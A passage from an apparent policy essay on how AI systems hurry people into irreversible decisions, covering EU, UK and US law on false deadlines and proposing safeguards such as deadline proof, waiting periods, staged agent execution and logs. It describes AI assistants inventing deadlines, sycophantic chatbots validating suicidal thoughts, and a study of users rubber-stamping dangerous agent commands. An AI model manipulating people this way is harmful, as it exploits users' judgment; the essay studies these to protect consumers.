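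Finally, the manipulation must have caused significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The preamble to the Act refers to important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Under the guidelines, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed also matter, so damaged eyesight would count for more than an unwanted coat. Process harm, as Akbulut and colleagues call it, is not enough on its own.

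Most laser operations go well, so the clinic could argue that serious harm was not likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false deadline leads 300 patients to have an operation they would otherwise have declined, and that each has a 1% chance of lasting damage. The chance that at least one of them suffers it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The Act mentions harm to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could rely on the 95% figure, though a court might not accept that reading.

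Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, but only if the vulnerability is due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. The same requirement of significant harm applies. A system that targeted poor pensioners could fall under this ban, but one that learned to press people late at night, when they are tired, probably would not, because tiredness is not on the list.

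### Human oversight under Article 14

An AI system can also hurry people by producing recommendations faster than anyone can judge them, as the eye clinic's software did when it gave its surgeon one minute per patient. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

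Neither article sets a minimum time for a review. The surgeon might have an override button and training in the risks of over-reliance, but only a minute for the review. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective, citing experiments like the one by Swaroop and colleagues, in which timers made people follow more of the AI's poor advice. The clinic would reply that the surgeon was always free to take longer.

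Nobody has to comply with these articles yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, so it would probably apply to the surgeon's software. The clinic's sales assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not govern a targeting system such as Maven.

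### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* to replace the 2005 directive. The act would keep the existing blacklist, including the ban on false deadlines. As a regulation, it would apply directly throughout the EU instead of through 27 sets of national rules. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, may still change it.

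Article 10 would extend the rule on manipulative interfaces beyond platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid all traders from designing or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would apply to the clinic's website. It would also cover interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour, so a regulator would not always have to find a false statement.

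An annex would add a second blacklist, of ten interface designs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, lists false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups among them. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* that the proposal also targets fake countdowns. The 2005 directive already covers a timer that falsely shows an offer is about to end, so a more specific ban would mainly make violations easier to prove. The Commission could later add designs to the new list without a new law, which might help if AI assistants develop tactics that nobody has thought to ban.

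The proposal also has rules for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. The legal scholar Christoph Busch called for such rules in August 2025, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, he says the rules fill a gap left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. If control only means approving each purchase, as in Shopify's checkout, the rules would give a hurried buyer no extra time.

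When a free trial ended, the customer would receive a reminder and would pay only after expressly agreeing to continue. Busch welcomes this rule but points out that a company could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

A tired or frightened customer might get less protection from the Act's definition of vulnerability. The definition would include any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which is broader than the current list of infirmity, age and credulity. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But a business could argue that an ordinary bad night's sleep is not grave enough.

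The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for large infringements across the EU. A separate regulation proposed on the same day would give the Commission the power to investigate these cases itself. National authorities would handle other cases, and their maximum fine in coordinated cross-border cases would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The new rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force, and Busch and colleagues' collection gives 2030 as the latest date for all of them to be binding.

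### Objections to the proposal

Digital rights campaigners think the proposal relies too much on users to protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), makes this argument in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Her main example is Article 17, which would require companies to let people turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the settings, like cookie banners, to be so tiresome that people blame the law.

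Her objection is strong for companion apps that plead with users to stay, since a lonely user may be the least likely to look for the off switch. It is weaker for false deadlines, which the proposal would ban outright. She welcomes this blacklist because, she writes, existing law often already prohibited these designs, but regulators had to prove each one unfair through complex legal assessments.

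Sibony and colleagues object to the Act's title because the Act would govern shops and doorstep sales as well as websites. They also think the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist, not only the part about digital practices. Under the current draft, if showroom salespeople found a new way to rush customers, banning it in all circumstances would take new legislation. AI makes the division between digital and other practices harder to maintain, because a voice agent that telephones a customer may not have an "online interface" but could make the same claim as the chatbot on the website.

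Businesses, by contrast, told the Commission's public consultation that existing law was sufficient. The consultation closed in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. A common argument is that the authorities only need to enforce the existing rules better. SVR Verbraucherfragen replies that enforcement can only be as good as the rules, and that unclear rules are hard to enforce. German press publishers have since called the proposal a "dangerous restriction" of their business models, according to epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

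The businesses are partly right about false deadlines. The EU's ban is clear and more than twenty years old, so inspections and fines would probably achieve more than new wording. The Commission says that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative marketing, which costs consumers €10.3 billion a year. But the 80% figure covers many tactics, and doesn't show how many sites use false deadlines or how many of those tactics the old law failed to cover.

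### False urgency in the UK and the United States

British law protects the woman in the original example, whose clinic quoted its price in pounds. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans false limited-time claims, closely following the EU's ban. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a business has broken this law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

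In an earlier case, the CMA investigated Wowcher, a website selling discounted goods and experiences, over its countdown timers and claims such as "Running out!". The CMA was concerned that many products cost the same or less after the timer reached zero. In 2024 Wowcher promised to change its practices. It also agreed to give customers more than £4 million in credit for a separate problem, a pre-ticked box that had signed them up for a paid membership.

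The United States has no equivalent federal blacklist. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Under the FTC's pricing guides, sellers should not advertise a "limited" offer that isn't limited. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the Act's ban, so state laws matter too.

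In 2022 the travel company Fareportal, which runs CheapOair, agreed to pay New York State $2.6 million over misleading messages on its sites. One message showed how many tickets were supposedly left at a given price. For a time, the company calculated this number by adding one to the number of tickets the customer had searched for, so a couple looking for two seats would read that only three remained. Another message showed a random number as the number of people looking at the same flight.

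A formula like Fareportal's is good evidence because anyone who reads it can see that the number is unrelated to ticket supply. A language model that invents a deadline has no such formula, so investigators would have to compare its conversations with the company's price records, as the CMA did with timers and prices.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Must the deadline be false? | Must harm be likely? | Largest fine |
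|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU blacklist, 2005 | Traders dealing with consumers | Yes | No | Set by each country |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Developers of AI systems, and those who use them professionally | No, but the technique must be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Yes, and it must be significant | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | No | No | 6% of worldwide turnover |
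| UK blacklist, 2024 | Traders dealing with consumers | Yes | No | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Most businesses | The claim must at least mislead | No | Usually none for a first violation |

### Real deadlines set to hurry people

If the clinic really raises its price at midnight, neither blacklist applies, even if it chose midnight only to hurry patients. A business that gets into trouble over a false timer can therefore make the timer true by raising the price for a day and then cutting it again. EU law makes this harder for shops selling goods, which must show the lowest price of the previous 30 days when they announce a reduction, but the rule doesn't cover services such as surgery.

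The 2005 directive also bans aggressive practices, which significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. The timing and persistence of a practice count as evidence that it is aggressive. An assistant that repeated a true deadline ten times to a woman who had twice asked to sleep on it might break this rule, but one that mentioned it once, politely, almost certainly would not. The AI Act is unlikely to help, because its preamble says that common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves manipulative.

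The proposed Article 10 could cover some of these cases, depending on what "manipulate" means. A deadline that the clinic openly announces can be manipulation under Klenk's account but not under Susser and colleagues'. Courts will probably prefer a narrower reading than Klenk's.

### Decisions outside the market

Consumer law covers dealings between traders and consumers, so it leaves out many irreversible decisions in which people aren't buying anything. Examples include deciding whether to accept a job offer that expires tonight, take a plea bargain, give up a child for adoption or request an assisted death. Another is a patient deciding whether to sign a consent form that her public hospital sent an hour before the deadline, though medical consent law may protect her.

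Article 5 of the AI Act can apply to all of these decisions if an AI system manipulates the person deciding, and significant harm would often be easier to show than in a sale. The article would not help the job candidate if a manager chose the deadline and an AI system merely passed it on, because the system would not have used a manipulative technique. In the United States, the ban on deceptive practices applies only to commerce, and the FTC has little power over most charities.

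### Advisers who are not traders

A general-purpose assistant may repeat a clinic's false deadline to someone who asked for neutral advice. The clinic is responsible for the claim, but it is less clear whether the assistant's developer is responsible for repeating it. The developer is a trader when it sells its own subscriptions, but in *RLvS* (2013) the Court of Justice held that the 2005 directive did not apply to a newspaper publisher that had printed sponsored articles promoting other companies' products. A developer could argue that it is in the same position as the publisher. That argument would be weaker if the developer earned a commission on each booking, since the directive also binds anyone acting on a trader's behalf.

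Private individuals can also use AI to rush each other. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write messages persuading his elderly mother to sign over her house by Friday, citing a tax deadline he has invented. He is not a trader, and the AI Act's duties for users do not apply to personal, non-professional activity. The developer might be liable if it had built a system that readily manipulates people, but not simply because one customer misused it. The mother would have to rely on older laws against fraud and undue influence, which might let her recover the house if her son had not already sold it.

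## Protections for irreversible decisions that AI mediates

A fine or a court order usually comes after the decision, which is too late for someone who has already had an operation. Procedures can take effect before the decision. Because they don't require anyone to prove manipulation first, they can also help where the law is weakest, such as when a seller sets a real deadline to hurry people. Campaigners and companies have proposed or built versions of several procedures, but nobody appears to have tested any of them on an irreversible AI-mediated decision, so their effectiveness there can only be inferred.

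### Explaining the deadline

Whenever an AI assistant mentions a deadline, it could state who set it, why, and what the person would lose by waiting. The eye clinic's assistant would have to tell the woman that the clinic set the midnight deadline, that the price then goes up by £50, and that she can still have the operation later. She would no longer think she might lose her chance of surgery. If the clinic had no good reason for the deadline, it would have to admit that or invent one.

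The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) counts limited-time offers as a form of "pressured selling". It asks developers to label paid content in plain language, but does not propose labels for deadlines. Labeling deadlines too would help most when one system passes on a claim from another. If a general-purpose assistant reports that "the clinic says its price ends at midnight", the user has a reason to check. If it says only that the price ends at midnight, the user may think it has already checked.

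Explaining a deadline takes a sentence or two, but a clinic can give a vague reason, such as "high demand", without consequence. Disclosure alone may also change little, because people can know who set a deadline and still hurry. It changed little for American buyers who knew of their right to cancel but never used it.

### Proof that the deadline is real

Several groups want businesses to carry more of the burden of proof. A policy brief on the Digital Fairness Act by Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) repeats an earlier proposal that traders should have to explain any sign of an unfair practice and disclose the relevant evidence. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, would require businesses to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. Mozilla's *Digital Fairness Act Consultation submission* (2025) would make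 platforms demonstrate that their designs are fair and extend protection to cover AI agents that steer users. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the European Commission consulted on a narrower version for cases where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting evidence.

If the clinic has to produce proof only after a complaint, it may be punished for a false deadline, but that won't stop the woman from having surgery the next morning. For an irreversible decision, the proof should exist before the assistant claims there is a deadline. The clinic could let its assistant mention a deadline only after finding it in the price records, and block any reply with a date that doesn't match. This would stop invented deadlines, including accidental ones.

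The clinic could get around the requirement by actually raising its price at midnight. The assistant could also say "I wouldn't leave this too long", which contains no date to check. AI judges and human labellers often disagree about what counts as pressure, so an automatic filter would probably miss some vague pressure and block some useful warnings. The clinic would also have to pay for the software and keep its records accurate. The Wowcher case shows that prices can expose a misleading timer, but not that requiring companies to keep proof would make such timers less common.

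### More time on request

A rule could require a business to extend a deadline for anyone who asks, unless something outside its control fixes the date. A hotel with one room left for Saturday could refuse, and so could a surgeon whose patient is getting worse. The eye clinic in the earlier example of two clinics would have to agree, and a week's extension would make it worthwhile for the woman to enquire at the second one.

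People have to ask for the extension, however, and the Deakin University survey suggests that few may do so. People may also hurry before they think of asking, as Swaroop's volunteers did under a timer they were free to ignore. The assistant should therefore mention the extension along with the deadline: "This price ends tonight, or next Friday if you would like more time." An AI agent acting for a buyer could ask every time, though nobody has tested how sellers would respond.

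Sellers would lose some sales that depended on buyers deciding quickly, and would sometimes hold an appointment for someone who never came back. They could raise their opening prices to recover the money, or use each request for more time to restart the sales conversation.

### A minimum interval after AI advice

Whether to require a wait between receiving an AI system's advice and acting on it depends on the inequality described earlier. The evidence for any particular length of wait is weak.

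A waiting period's start matters as well as its length. If seven days run from the assistant's first message, it can keep selling all week. But if the seven days restart with each sales message, every reminder that appointments are filling up delays the clinic's income, which in theory gives the clinic a reason to leave her alone. None of the waiting periods described earlier works this way.

The rule would need to distinguish selling from answering questions. A patient who asks on the fifth day whether she can drive after surgery shouldn't have to restart the week-long wait. Clinics could exploit that exception by putting sales talk into their answers, or have a person telephone instead. They might also label ordinary appointments as urgent to avoid the wait.

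### Opt-in confirmation that an agent cannot give

With opt-in confirmation, a sale does not go through if the buyer does nothing, but an AI agent could undermine this protection by confirming automatically. The buyer should therefore have to confirm in a way that the agent cannot, such as by speaking to someone or using a separate device.

The design of the question matters too. The Center for Democracy & Technology describes a ChatGPT message suggesting that the user take a break. A large black button reads "keep chatting", while the option to stop is small text reading "This was helpful". A clinic could make its "keep my booking" button just as prominent. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

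Requiring people to confirm an agreement mainly harms those who want it but forget to confirm, because they might lose a place on an operating list and not get it back. A neutral person or organisation should therefore ask them rather than wait for a reply.

### Review by someone with no stake

A reviewer with no stake in the decision can notice signs of pressure that a waiting period may not reveal, such as a relative who answers every question for the patient. Review is therefore the best protection against pressure that lasts for weeks. It can also take only minutes, so it remains possible when there is no time to wait.

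Suppose a nurse spends 20 minutes with each patient who books laser surgery, at a cost of £20 per patient. In the earlier example, mistakes cost an average of £1,000 per patient, so the conversation would be worthwhile if it revealed more than 2% of those mistakes.

Operators can defeat review by choosing reviewers who tend to agree, replacing one who has doubts, as happened with Mrs B's first assessor, or assigning reviewers so many cases that they barely look at each one. A reviewer should talk to the person, not just read an AI-written summary, and should form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. The evidence for independent review is mostly indirect, since Australia introduced independent referrals together with a stricter waiting period, which makes their effects hard to separate.

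### Agents that prepare but do not complete

Staged execution lets an AI agent prepare an action but not complete it. An agent could compare eye clinics, fill in the booking form and draft the payment, then wait for the user's approval. This gives the user a chance to notice that the agent has relied on a false deadline, whether it came from a seller or from the user's own mistake.

Companies are building these protections into payments. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts before buying something and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them. The article points out that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes.

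The pause helps only if people look at what they are approving. Some of the best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. In manual mode, it asks permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

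In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and one request in each coding session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

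The testers were not working on real projects and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own affairs. Anthropic also used the study to support a product change that made the automated check the default for many users in August 2026. The check looks for dangerous commands, which are easier to recognise than a purchase that someone will regret. It could stop an agent from paying the wrong clinic, but it couldn't determine whether the woman really wanted surgery.

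People may pay more attention when an AI asks them fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervising agents on multi-step tasks disliked confirming only at the end, and typically had to search the agent's history from the beginning to find a mistake. Confirming every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task without the agent. Participants wanted some checkpoints during the task, and accepted fewer when the agent was accurate.

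For an irreversible decision, these results suggest asking the person to approve the plan and then, after a delay, the final act. Some acts could also be made impossible for the agent to perform. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to take one has to run it themselves or switch modes. Similarly, a booking agent could be unable to sign a surgical consent form.

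An operator could evade staged execution by splitting an irreversible act into small steps, none of which seems to need approval. Confirmation pages on sellers' websites may also fail, because an agent can click through a page meant for a person. *Affora* (2026) found that added confirmation steps made AI agents use more resources to complete tasks, but did not measure whether they made the tasks safer. For users, the main drawback is lost time, but someone who is asleep when the agent stops for approval could miss a real deadline.

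### Logs of who knew what, and when

A log can show afterwards who rushed a decision, although it can't prevent the rush. It should record when a document was ready, when it reached the patient, when anyone first mentioned a deadline, and when the patient agreed. For the patient whose consent document arrived an hour before the deadline, the log would show that the document had been ready days earlier, and an investigator could check whether other patients' documents had also been delayed.

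Payment records may currently show a bank what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments, is working on a way to share that information with the companies involved in a payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Such a record could show whether the woman told her agent to book by midnight, but the clinic's log would still be needed to show where she got the idea.

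A business that keeps its own log could alter it, or mark documents as ready only when it sends them. Storing a copy elsewhere would prevent later changes, but not false entries. Logs also threaten privacy, because conversations about surgery or death are among the most sensitive. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommends that chatbot developers collect only the data they need. A business could follow this advice by logging times and the source of each deadline instead of whole conversations. It is unknown whether such logs would deter late delivery.

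### Choosing protections for a decision

The harder a decision is to reverse, the more protection it deserves. Someone buying a returnable coat needs little more than an honest price and a right of withdrawal, whereas surgery justifies safeguards that apply before the operation. Delay can be one of these safeguards if waiting would do little harm. If waiting could also cause permanent harm, the person needs better information or a second opinion immediately.

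The AI operator's stake affects which mistakes are likely. A clinic that earns money from each booking has a reason to hurry people, so someone else should check its deadlines. A hospital that gains nothing from an extra operation may still use software that makes mistakes, so checking accuracy matters more there than checking for sales pressure. Some operators gain when people do nothing. An insurer benefits if a customer misses the deadline for an appeal, so a compulsory wait would help it. The customer needs a prompt, accurate reminder from the insurer's AI assistant, and more time if the reminder is sent late.

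Some programmers already check an AI's work more closely when the stakes are higher. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code work without prompts on his own code, but reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

| Protection | Most useful when | Not enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the deadline | There is any deadline, including a medical one | The operator profits from hurry |
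| Proof of the deadline | The operator gains from a quick yes | The deadline is true but exists to hurry people |
| More time on request | The operator chose the deadline | Illness or another outside event sets it |
| Minimum interval | The act is irreversible and waiting is cheap | Waiting could cause permanent harm |
| Opt-in confirmation | The person can easily make a lapsed agreement again | The person could lose a scarce place |
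| Review by someone with no stake | Pressure may last, or there is no time to wait | The operator picks or rushes the reviewers |
| Staged execution | An AI agent could complete the act | People approve requests by habit |
| Logs | An operator controls when information arrives | The person needs protection before the act |

### A solar contract sold by a chatbot

A solar company's chatbot offers a homeowner panels for £9,000, paid for with a ten-year loan. It adds that a £1,000 government grant ends on Friday. The company benefits if the homeowner accepts quickly, and the panels are expensive to remove once installed.

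The first protection should be to have the chatbot mention the grant only with a link to the official announcement, so the homeowner can check it. Suppose there is no Friday deadline and the panels would save £600 a year. Waiting a week then costs the homeowner about £12. If 10% of these contracts are mistakes that cost £4,000 each, and the wait reveals a fifth of those mistakes, it saves an average of £80 per customer.

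The company should take no payment and start no work until the homeowner confirms the contract a week later. Someone other than the lender should ask for confirmation, because the lender also profits from the loan. The homeowner's own AI agent may compare quotes during the week but may not confirm the contract.

If the grant really does end on Friday, a one-week wait with no exceptions would cost the homeowner £1,012, including the £1,000 grant, to prevent an average loss of £80. The best solution would be to let the homeowner claim the grant by Friday but cancel without charge before installation. If the grant's rules don't allow this, an independent adviser could speak to the homeowner before Friday.

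### An operation booked through a hospital assistant

A man is waiting for a knee replacement. At six in the evening, the hospital's AI assistant offers him a cancelled slot for the next morning and asks for an answer within an hour. The deadline is real because the hospital needs time to offer the slot to someone else. He can't reverse the operation, but refusing might mean three more months of pain.

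When a hospital gives a patient an hour to accept a cancelled surgery slot, how long he has had information about the risks matters more than how long he has had the offer. If he discussed the risks with his surgeon a month ago and has been hoping for a cancellation since, another week's wait would only prolong his pain. If he first receives the document about risks with the offer, an hour is too short, and the hospital should give the slot to someone else.

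The hospital could avoid most of the problem by offering short-notice slots only to patients who have already had the consultation and asked to join a list. The assistant should check the log before making an offer, and tell the patient truthfully that he will keep his place in the queue if he refuses. It can hold the slot for him, but the surgeon must still confirm his consent in person the next morning, and he should be able to change his mind then without penalty.

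Opt-in confirmation would be a poor choice here, because he would lose the slot if he missed the message. Letting him ask for more time wouldn't help much either, since the operating room will be free tomorrow whether he is ready or not.

### An assisted-death request after long conversations with a chatbot

A woman with terminal cancer asks her doctor for an assisted death, which is legal where she lives. She has discussed it with a chatbot almost every night for two months. Those conversations might show that her wish is settled, but they might also have helped produce it, because chatbots tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. In a lawsuit that the Center for Democracy & Technology cites, the parents of Adam Raine, a child who died by suicide, allege that a chatbot presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate.

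The chatbot's developer earns nothing from her death but may earn more if she keeps talking, so its interests don't match hers. The waiting period should start when she asks a person who can assess her. The two months of conversation should not count towards it, since no clinician has assessed her during that time. For the reasons given earlier, the waiting period should be short, with a narrow exception.

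A waiting period won't correct a chatbot's influence if a patient goes back to the same conversation every night. A clinician with no stake in the outcome should talk to her alone, ask what has changed, and find out whether better pain relief or help at home would change her mind. The clinician could also ask what the chatbot told her about her illness, since it may have given her a false idea of how long she has to live. She should be free to keep the chatbot conversations themselves private.

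An AI system could help her find a doctor or prepare questions, but it should not submit the request, arrange the assessors or press her to act before she loses capacity. The risk of losing capacity is real, and she needs to hear about it from someone who can judge how soon it might happen.

If she were instead suicidal and had no such request pending with a doctor, her conversations with the chatbot would be a reason to get her human help at once. A waiting period would protect her only if people used it to keep her safe and treat the crisis.

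### Emergency surgery advised by AI

If software reads a patient's scan, warns that part of the bowel has lost its blood supply, and recommends surgery within the hour, a minimum waiting period would do far more harm than good. Opt-in confirmation would also be wrong, because a patient who became too ill to reply would lose the operation by default.

A very short check could still be worthwhile. In that example, a day's delay cost £5,000 on average, so if the risk rises steadily, five minutes would cost about £17. A check that found only a tenth of the mistakes would be worth £250. If possible, the surgeon should therefore look at the scan before reading the software's recommendation. Where even five minutes could be fatal, staff should start preparing the operating room during the check.

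The surgeon might also be wrong to overrule the software. *The PERFORM Study* found that time pressure reduced trainee doctors' accuracy much more than the AI models'. If the surgeon and the software disagree, a second specialist should review the case immediately while preparations continue. Always following the surgeon's first impression could deny some patients an operation they needed.

The patient, if capable of deciding, should hear what the scan shows, why the deadline exists and what waiting would risk. The hospital should log the software's advice, the surgeon's initial judgment and the time of each. The log can't help this patient, but the hospital can use it to check whether the software is raising false alarms or surgeons are getting too little time.

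### Objections

Repeated requests for confirmation teach people to click through, as the experiment with Claude Code's testers suggests. They also lead people to switch the protection off. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. This is a strong argument against frequent prompts that people can dismiss with a click, but a weaker one against a seven-day wait, which nobody can click through, or a conversation with a nurse. But if websites asked for the same confirmation before selling a coat as before booking an operation, people would carry the habit of clicking through from one to the other. Lawmakers should therefore leave cheap, reversible purchases out of these rules.

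Honest sellers would also bear some of the cost. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, argues in *Digital fairness* (2025) that Europe should enforce its existing law instead of duplicating it. Năsulea and Năsulea, in *Digital Fairness Without Red Tape*, warn that new rules would burden small and medium-sized businesses disproportionately. They have a point about fixed costs. If software that checks deadlines costs £2,000 a year, a clinic with 100 patients pays £20 per patient, while a chain with 10,000 pays 20p. A regulator could reduce the difference by providing a free standard tool, or by letting a small clinic print the deadline on its price list and ban its assistant from mentioning deadlines.

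Having to prove that a deadline is real burdens honest sellers much less than dishonest ones, who would have to drop the claim. A compulsory waiting period is harder on honest sellers than a proof requirement because their customers must wait too, although their rivals' customers face the same delay. Honest sellers might gain if buyers stopped losing money to businesses that hurry them. That gain depends on enforcement, because impatient customers would go to dishonest sellers if only honest ones observed the waiting period.

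Operators would probably respond to a waiting period by applying pressure before it started. An AI assistant could spend three weeks building a woman's enthusiasm for surgery, then begin the compulsory week only when she seemed certain to proceed. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the Act's chapter on digital practices. The ban might help with evasion of those rules, but it would not cover a waiting period set by medical law.

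Starting the waiting period after the last sales message would relieve some of this pressure, because the patient's excitement could fade during the wait. Her sense of commitment may last longer, especially if the assistant had her write out her reasons for wanting the operation, and another week might not change it. An independent nurse could ask her which reasons were hers and which the assistant suggested, and whether she would still book if the price were the same next month.
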